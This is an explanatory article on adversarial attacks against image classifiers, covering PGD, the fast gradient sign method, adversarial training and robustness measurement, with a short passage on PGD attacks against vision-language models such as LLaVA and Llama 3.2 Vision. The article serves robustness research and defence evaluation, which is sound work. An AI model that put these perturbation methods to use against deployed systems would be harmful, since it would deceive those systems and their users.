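# Projected gradient descent and trust-region attacks on image classifiers

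## Two ways to measure how easily an image classifier is fooled

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and often a person cannot see the change. Researchers demonstrated adversarial attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two groups independently found in 2013 an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients.

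Researchers now use attacks to test defences, which are classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. They attack the classifier and count the images it still labels correctly. Two attacks used for this are projected gradient descent (PGD) and the trust-region attack. PGD searches for changes to an image within a fixed size limit, so it tests whether a change that small can fool the classifier. The trust-region attack has no overall limit and looks for a small change that works, so it estimates how large a change is needed.

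### What the classifier computes and what the attacker sees

The network receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour one. Most of the test images come from three datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

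The network turns the list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. This doesn't change which class ranks first. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus another class's logit, and the classifier mislabels the image when the margin for any other class falls below zero.

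Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is on an image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the true class. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the image. The result, the input gradient, has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network for the logits and one backward pass for the derivatives. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, counts each pass as one query and measures an attack's computation in queries.

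Computing this gradient directly requires the weights, so the attack is white-box. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and concedes that this is a very strong assumption. Researchers make it to test against the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) borrows a further argument from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

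### Norms and units

The perturbation, δ, is the list of changes to the pixel values. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 picture from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 0.55. An L-infinity limit lets an attacker change every value, provided each change is small, while an L2 limit also permits large changes to a few values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used both norms and a count of altered pixels, and declined to say which measure is best. None of the three matches human perception exactly.

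The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attack is allowed to make to an image. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers give ε on that scale, while others divide by 255 first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use both scales in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with ε set to 8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. On the same scale, the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that appear below in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences.

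| Dataset and norm | Budget as usually written | On the 0–255 scale | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8 or 8/255 | 8 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 4 | 0.016 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.3 | 76.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 127.5 | 0.5 |

Such limits are meant to ensure that no change within them alters the true label. On CIFAR-10, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, judged perturbations of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale barely detectable, and found that by 30 the subject was hard to recognise. Handwritten digits stay recognisable under larger perturbations, so the limit for MNIST can be 0.3 on a 0–1 scale.

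Some papers instead report relative size, the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the image. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 norm of about 27.7, so the L2 budget of 0.5 is 1.8% of it. The same budget would be a larger share of a darker picture, so no single factor converts relative sizes into budgets. The conversion is easier with L-infinity, where the norm of an image is its brightest value. If that value is close to 1, the relative and absolute sizes are nearly equal.

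### The two problems

Let x be an image, y its true label and L the loss. The attacker can set out to solve either of these:

Bounded: among all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, find the one that maximises L(x + δ, y).

Unbounded: among all δ for which the classifier's label for x + δ is not y, find the one that minimises ‖δ‖.

In both problems, the altered pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not an image. PGD addresses the first problem, which is to find how much damage a change of a fixed size can do. The trust-region attack addresses the second, which is to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Bouniot and colleagues call the two problems bounded and unbounded, Cinà and colleagues call them FixedBudget and MinNorm, and *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey of defences, uses the terms maximum-confidence and minimum-norm attacks.

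An "unbounded" attack has no perturbation budget set in advance, but the perturbations it finds are usually small because it tries to keep them small. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) reports average relative sizes between 0.5% and 1.6% on four CIFAR-10 networks, and 9.5% for the image that needed the largest change. The attack returns larger perturbations when a network has a working defence, because smaller ones no longer fool it.

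The success rate of an unbounded attack is therefore almost uninformative, because any attack should succeed every time if it can change the image enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey, on which no classifier can do better than guess. They recommend reporting the distances instead, and treating a success rate below 100% for an unbounded attack as a sign that the attack has a bug.

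In the bounded problem, a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. For example, a ten-class network might give one picture 40% for the true class and under 7% for each of the others, and give a second picture 45% for the true class and 50% for another class. The first picture has the higher loss, but only the second is mislabelled. Many attacks avoid this mismatch by reducing the logit margin, the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, which becomes negative exactly when the label changes.

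### A classifier with two pixels

A toy example makes both problems solvable by hand. Take an image with two pixel values, x = (0.6, 0.5), and a classifier with two classes whose logit margin is

2x₁ + x₂ − 1.4

At x the margin is 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.4 = 0.3, so the classifier labels x correctly. Softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. Changing the first pixel, whose coefficient is 2, reduces the margin most per unit of change.

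Changing the second pixel by as much as the first does not increase the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, so the smallest perturbation changes both. Lowering both by t reduces the margin by 2t + t = 3t. The margin reaches zero at t = 0.3/3 = 0.1, which puts the image at (0.5, 0.4), on the boundary between the classes. Lowering the pixels any further changes the label. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size 0.1.

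Under the L2 norm, the shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary, along the direction (2, 1). Its length is the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the coefficients, 0.3/√5, or about 0.134, and it ends at (0.48, 0.44). The L-infinity solution is longer in L2, at 0.141, but this route is longer in L-infinity because it changes the first pixel by 0.12.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general rule for linear classifiers, which is to divide the margin by the sum of the absolute coefficients for L-infinity, or by their Euclidean length for L2. In a deep network the coefficients (the gradient of the margin) change as the image changes, so the rule holds only approximately and only for small changes to the image, and attacks have to proceed in steps.

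In the toy example, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.05 can at most reduce the margin to 0.15 and raise the loss to 0.621, so the label stays correct. With ε = 0.15, the attacker can reduce the margin to −0.15 and raise the loss to 0.771, which makes the label wrong. Each of these results applies to only one budget, whereas the distance of 0.1 tells us that the attacker can change the label with any budget above 0.1 but not with a smaller one.

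### From distances to an accuracy curve

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Plotting it against ε gives the accuracy curve, which starts at the accuracy on unaltered images and never rises as ε grows. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write the curve in terms of the second problem. If d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel x, with d(x) = 0 for an image it already gets wrong, then robust accuracy at ε is the fraction of images with d(x) greater than ε.

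Suppose a test set has ten images. The classifier gets one wrong before any attack, and the smallest changes that make it misclassify the other nine have L-infinity distances of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 20 on the 0–255 scale. Ordinary accuracy is 90%. Accuracy under attack is 60% at a budget of 4, because six of the distances are larger than 4. It is 40% at a budget of 8 and 10% at a budget of 16. Each figure comes from counting the distances above the budget, so, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) observes, the budget can be chosen after the attack has been run.

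A perfect bounded attack at a budget of 8 would return the single figure 40%, without showing whether the five images it fooled had needed changes of 7 or of 1. The sizes of the perturbations it found would not show this either, because an attack that maximizes the loss tends to use its whole budget. Drawing the curve requires repeating the attack at each budget or, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, running a binary search on the budget for each image, which in effect turns a bounded attack into an unbounded one. This can matter when comparing defences, because the curves of two models may cross, so the better model at a budget of 8 may be the worse one at 16.

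### Why attacks overstate robustness

All of this assumes exact answers, but attacks on deep networks rely on searches, which can miss the smallest change that fools the classifier. In the toy example, an attack that changed only the second pixel would have to lower it by 0.3 to reach the boundary, so the measured distance would be three times the true distance. With a budget of 0.15, the attack would fail, and the tester would record the image as robust even though a change of just over 0.1 can fool the classifier.

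The error is always an overestimate of robustness. A successful attack can be checked by feeding the altered image to the classifier and measuring the change, so a success within the budget proves that the image is vulnerable. A failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust. In the ten-image example, if an unbounded attack returns distances that are all 1.5 times the true distances, the image at 6 appears at 9, and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 8 is 50% instead of the true 40%. A bounded attack that misses one vulnerable image produces the same error. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and when two attacks give different figures for the same model, images and budget, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

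Computing robust accuracy exactly is generally infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. This bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. RobustBench omits these bounds and ranks defences using attacks alone.

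A weaker attack gives a looser upper bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network with DeepFool, their step-by-step version of the linear rule, and with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. The average L2 perturbation was 2.3% of the image's norm with DeepFool and 12% with the fast gradient sign method, so the weaker attack made the network look about five times as robust. Carlini and Wagner found a more extreme case in defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Using their own attacks, they found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks, and they concluded that distillation had added little robustness.

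## The PGD attack and the MIT networks trained to resist it

PGD grew out of a much cheaper attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the input gradient once and changes every pixel value by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the input gradient, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (an entry of exactly zero stays zero).

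The rule comes from treating the loss as linear near the image. Each pixel value then contributes separately, so the largest increase within an L-infinity budget comes from moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, however small its coefficient. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 coefficients, all with a magnitude of 0.01. Changing one pixel value by 8/255 shifts the margin by only 0.0003, but 3,072 such shifts in the same direction add up to 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the margin by about 0.02, because most of the contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because of this accumulation, not because they are extremely non-linear. Images have many pixels, and designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train.

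The method is exact for a linear classifier. On a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deeper MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as support for their linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and compute a different linear function in each. If the explanation were right, an image and its one-step adversarial example should lie in the same region. They usually lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. This counts against the explanation more than against the attack, which works on undefended networks. It also suggests that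 one step will often miss the worst perturbation.

### Smaller steps, and a failed defence

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. Suppose darkening a pixel raises the loss until the change reaches 0.02 and lowers it after that. With a budget of 0.1, the one-step attack darkens the pixel by 0.1 and overshoots the peak. An attack that moves by 0.01 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each move stays close to the peak.

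Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. At every step they changed each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, then clipped any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8, two more than needed to reach the edge of the budget. They compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network even at the smallest budget, 2, but larger budgets up to 32 hardly lowered it further. The iterative method produced better adversarial images at budgets below 48, with finer changes that left the picture recognisable.

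The difference between the two attacks matters most for defence. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Half of their training loss came from unaltered images and half from one-step examples. On MNIST, this cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

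*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet. Its one-step attack pushed each image towards the class that the network ranked least likely. At a budget of 8, an ordinary network kept 27.2% accuracy under this attack and an adversarially trained one kept 74.5%, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. An iterative version of the same attack reduced accuracy to 1.8% for the ordinary network and 3.0% for the trained one. The training had protected the network against the one-step attack, but other perturbations within the same budget could still fool it.

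They also found that a network trained on fast gradient sign examples could classify such examples more accurately than the unaltered pictures, an effect they named label leaking. The attack uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a single signed step turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose patterns vary more. They tried training on iterative examples instead, but it didn't help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

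### The PGD update

Mądry and colleagues, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the remedy work on smaller datasets in 2017. Their attack is the basic iterative method with a random starting point, and they gave it the name of the standard optimisation method that it resembles. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the limits. The attacker proceeds as follows:

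1. Pick a random perturbation within the budget and add it to the original image x.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that now lies outside the limits back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as descent on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that the name has stuck despite the ascent sign.

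Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient. In the two-pixel classifier of the previous section, the gradient of the loss at the original image is (−0.85, −0.43). If the margin there were 10 instead of 0.3, the gradient would be about (−0.00009, −0.00005), and a step proportional to it would barely change the image. A signed step has the same length in both cases. Mądry and colleagues chose it because it makes the step size easier to set. With α = 0.01, for example, ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.1.

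Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) showed in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that the signed step used in PGD is an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, set by the current gradient alone. Classical convergence proofs for projected gradient methods do not cover step sizes chosen this way, and the method can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. PGD is therefore not guaranteed to end at the highest loss within the budget, or even at a local maximum, and the evidence for its effectiveness comes from experiments.

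The projection is simple under the L-infinity norm because the limits apply to each pixel value separately. If a step has moved a value to v, and its original value was xᵢ, the projected value is

min( 1, xᵢ + ε, max( 0, xᵢ − ε, v ) )

A pixel that started at 0.02 with a budget of 0.08 can therefore end anywhere from 0 to 0.10. This range follows from the clipping formula of Kurakin and colleagues on a 0–1 scale, and Tao and colleagues confirm that the formula is an exact projection onto the allowed set.

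A random start lets the attacker repeat the attack from a different point. With 20 restarts, the tester attacks each image 20 times and counts it as robust only if the network labels it correctly every time. More restarts can only lower the measured robust accuracy, but each one takes as much computation as the first. An attack of 100 steps with 20 restarts computes 2,000 gradients per image, which takes 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes through the network.

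The L2 version changes the step, the projection and the random start. The attacker divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its signs, then multiplies by α, so every step has an L2 length of α. If the total perturbation is then longer than ε, the attacker scales it back to length ε without changing its direction. Clipping the pixels to the valid range afterwards never moves them further from their original values, so the result stays within the budget. For the random start, *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which applies L2 PGD to radio signals, draws a Gaussian vector and scales it to length ε, so the attack starts on the edge of the allowed ball.

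### PGD on the two-pixel classifier

The classifier from the previous section has the margin 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.4 and labels the image (0.6, 0.5) correctly with a margin of 0.3. In this example, L-infinity PGD starts from that image without a random perturbation and takes steps of 0.03. Both entries of the gradient of the loss are negative everywhere, so each step lowers both pixels by 0.03 and the margin by 0.09 until the projection limits the change.

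| Step | Image, budget 0.08 | Margin | Image, budget 0.12 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.30 | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.57, 0.47) | 0.21 | (0.57, 0.47) | 0.21 |
| 2 | (0.54, 0.44) | 0.12 | (0.54, 0.44) | 0.12 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.42) | 0.06 | (0.51, 0.41) | 0.03 |
| 4 | (0.52, 0.42) | 0.06 | (0.48, 0.38) | −0.06 |

With a budget of 0.08, the third step would lower each pixel by 0.09 in total, and the projection cuts this to 0.08. The fourth step ends at the same point, so the attack fails with the margin still at 0.06. No attack could succeed within this budget, since the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size 0.1. With a budget of 0.12, the fourth step uses the whole budget, takes the margin below zero and changes the label.

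Under the L2 norm, a step of length 0.03 moves the image along the direction (−2, −1) and lowers the margin by 0.03 × √5, or about 0.067. The label changes on the fifth step, at a distance of 0.15, if the budget allows it. A single step of the fast gradient sign method would also have given the correct result at both L-infinity budgets. PGD's extra steps help only when the gradient changes along the way, as it does in a deep network.

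### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put the attack and the defence into one formula. With θ for the network's weights, training should solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attacker's bounded problem from the previous section, applied to the current network. In the outer minimization, the defender adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. Earlier methods fit the same formula. Training on fast gradient sign examples, for instance, uses a linear approximation in place of the inner maximum.

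For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation can be found without a search. Goodfellow and colleagues had worked out that it lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the toy example, with a budget of 0.08, the reduction is 0.08 × 3 = 0.24, which leaves the margin of 0.06 that PGD reached. Adversarial training of such a classifier is ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε times that sum, so it penalizes large coefficients.

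For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the inner solver. For each batch of training images, they ran the attack against the current weights and then took an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. This step may not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, says that if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum, the gradient of the loss at that perturbation gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Neither condition holds here, because common network components make the loss non-smooth in places and PGD finds local maxima at best. Mądry and colleagues argued that the non-smooth points are too rare to matter, and that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region. They also pointed to their training runs, in which the loss on adversarial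 examples fell steadily.

If the formula's inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can produce a large loss, so no attack within that budget can succeed, whatever its method. But this guarantee concerns the true maximum, which PGD may not reach, so its usefulness depends heavily on how close PGD gets.

### The case for a universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss levelled off, using both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. On each network, the final losses for an image fell in a narrow cluster with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

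The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD was therefore reaching many separate peaks of nearly equal height. Researchers had observed something similar in ordinary training, where different runs end at different weights with almost the same loss.

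From this they conjectured that PGD is "universal" among first-order attacks, which rely on the gradients of the loss and on no higher derivatives. By this they meant that no other first-order attack will find significantly better maxima. If so, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it. Security against first-order attacks would be valuable because practically all of machine learning relies on first-order methods.

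When 100,000 random starts produce no outlier, one can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to one. PGD is therefore unlikely to reach a much higher peak from a random start, but such a peak may still exist, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, and the result is little evidence about whether a different algorithm would find it. All the runs used the same loss, the same signed steps and the same networks, so their agreement shows that PGD is consistent, but it could be consistently missing higher peaks. The experiment also covered only ten images.

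They offered further support from their trained networks, which withstood other attacks about as well as they withstood PGD, or better. One of these attacks used the loss function of Carlini and Wagner, which targets the logits instead of the cross-entropy. It left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.8% accuracy, against 45.8% for PGD. But they also used PGD to optimise that loss, so only the goal of the search changed, not the method. The remaining attacks were weaker by design, since most of them built the perturbation on another network and transferred it. A hard test of the conjecture would need a first-order attack designed to succeed where PGD fails. Such attacks came later, as did defences that stopped PGD by gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to the attack.

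### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with 40 PGD steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. An ordinary network of the same design reached 99.2%, but the one-step attack alone brought it down to 6.4%. Against the adversarially trained network, the one-step attack left 95.6%, and PGD lowered this as they spent more computation on it:

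| Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 3.9 points, or about 390 of the 10,000 test digits, all of which would have counted as robust in the test that used less compute. Longer runs may help partly because a pixel value that starts at the lower edge of a budget of 0.3 needs 60 steps of 0.01 to reach the upper edge, and a 40-step attack cannot get there. The gain from restarts also qualifies the claim that the peaks are nearly equal, because even if their heights differ little, the difference determines the label for a few digits in every hundred.

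The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, these filters set every pixel value below some threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds suit MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but they seem unlikely to carry over to photographs.

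The same network also seemed to resist L2 attacks, although they had trained it only against L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy under PGD stayed quite high even at an L2 budget of 4.5, which is large enough that the altered digits could confuse a person. This result may overstate the network's robustness, because a pixel below the threshold has zero gradient. An attack that follows gradients won't change that pixel, even if a larger change would affect the network's output.

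CIFAR-10 was harder. Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, with layers ten times as wide as usual. They trained it against 7-step PGD attacks with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They also trained two copies differently for comparison.

| Wide CIFAR-10 network trained on | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
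|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows the ImageNet failure most clearly. The network was more accurate under the attack it trained on than on unaltered images, which is label leaking, and it got every image wrong under PGD. The bottom row shows a real improvement in robustness, though accuracy on unaltered images fell by about eight points. Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack used, since testing this network with only the one-step method would have overstated its robustness by ten points.

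Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". They published the code and invited others to break both networks. AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks from 2020, has since lowered the CIFAR-10 figure a little further. Still, in 2017 the two networks were among the first defences to hold up against an iterative attack with full access to the weights, and PGD became the standard attack for testing new defences.

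The network's size partly explains why this worked when the ImageNet attempt had not. The narrower version of the CIFAR-10 network, trained in the same way, reached only 79.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples gave the same answer for every digit. A boundary that keeps every image in a box around each training example on the correct side has to be more complex than one that separates only the examples.

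The other obstacle was computation, because every attack step requires a full forward and backward pass. Training with 7-step PGD therefore takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, which ran on 53 machines, each with its own graphics processor.

The 45.8% figure also depends on training settings unrelated to the attack. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind dozens of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found them inconsistent. A slight change in weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Later researchers had obtained much higher robustness than the MIT group by using PGD training with other settings. Stopping the training before the network overfitted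 to its adversarial examples matched the gains of almost all the improvements proposed in the meantime. Better settings may therefore explain why a new defence beats the 2017 network by five points.

### What happens along the attack's path

Most evaluations record only where PGD ends. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) examined the steps along the way and found that the attack often loops on images where it fails to fool the network. The toy run with a budget of 0.08 is the simplest case, since every step after the third returns to the same point. Longer loops occur when a peak lies between two positions that the fixed step can reach. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by 0.04. Steps of 0.03 take the change from 0 to 0.03 and then to 0.06, past the peak. The next step goes back to 0.03, and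 the change keeps alternating between 0.03 and 0.06.

When PGD uses a fixed step size and keeps no memory of earlier gradients, each perturbation fully determines the next. If the attack returns to a perturbation it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence indefinitely. None of the perturbations in that loop fooled the network the first time, so none will later, and the tester can stop the attack without changing the result. Doldo and colleagues stored a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and ended the attack when one recurred.

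They tried this on 12 defended networks from RobustBench with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. The measured robust accuracy was identical with and without the early exit, which follows from the argument. The number of steps fell by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet networks and by 42% on the fifth. On the three CIFAR-10 networks it fell by between 46% and 96%. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, it fell by more than 95% for two networks. For the other two it fell by less than 2%, because loops rarely formed within the limit.

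In the same runs, half of PGD's successful attacks took at most three steps on 11 of the 12 networks, and at most two on the other. Most of the computation in a long evaluation goes to images whose predicted label never changes, but testers keep the step limit high because a few change only after hundreds of steps.

Doldo and colleagues also used the saved steps for fresh random starts. This changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR networks, which fits the MIT finding that different starts reach about the same loss. They also compared fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD, a variant with an adaptive step size that others had proposed partly to avoid such loops. With both attacks limited to 500 steps per image, plain PGD reduced accuracy more on five of the seven networks, in three cases by more than ten points. Gaps that large are surprising between two attacks that follow the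 same gradients, and they may be partly due to the particular set-up, but they are at least a reason to run both.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether the path an attack takes reveals how robust a network is. Durgule trained one small network design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in three ways: on unaltered images, with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.1, and with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.2. Durgule then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network and recorded the loss, gradient and predicted label at every step.

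| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose almost identically along the path and ended only 0.05 apart. Durgule concluded that loss curves do not reveal robustness, since the networks' accuracies differ by 60 points at a budget of 0.2. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust, so they should look similar. Durgule also reports that the step at which an image first changes label clearly separates the networks. But the accuracies in the table suggest only a small difference, since at least 85% of correctly classified images should survive the attack on one network and 89% on the other.

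The result for gradient directions is more convincing. Durgule measured how closely successive gradients align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The two networks had nearly the same robust accuracy at that budget, so the steadiness of the gradient did not indicate how robust a network was. The evidence covers one dataset and one small network.

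### PGD on vision-language models

PGD needs only a loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, so researchers have also used it against models that answer questions about pictures. The loss in these attacks rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the expected text. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two such models with freely available weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions from a standard test. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% and Llama's from 42.8% to 33.0%. Meta had reported 75.2% for Llama on the full test, and Fox and colleagues attributed most of the gap between that figure and their 42.8% baseline to their own prompts and settings.

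They judged Llama the more robust of the two because its accuracy fell by only about 10 points even at the largest budget, against 36 for LLaVA. The evidence for that ranking is weak. Llama's accuracy under attack was 32.4% at a budget of 4/255 but 37.4% at 128/255, whereas a thorough search on the same questions would have lowered accuracy at least as much with the larger budget. At 255/255 the attack could have replaced each picture with any other, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been guessable from the question alone, but the attack, which took between 5 and 30 steps, was probably also far from finding the worst image.

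## The trust-region attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers

Yao and colleagues introduced the trust-region attack in 2018 and compared it mainly with two unbounded attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Unlike PGD, these search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool was fast but often returned larger perturbations than necessary, and Carlini-Wagner found smaller ones but took much longer. Yao and colleagues wanted perturbations as small as Carlini-Wagner's in much less time.

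### DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool estimates the distance from the image to the boundary with each wrong class using the rule for linear classifiers, which divides the margin by the size of its gradient. It moves the image to the boundary that appears nearest, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. The image can end up exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

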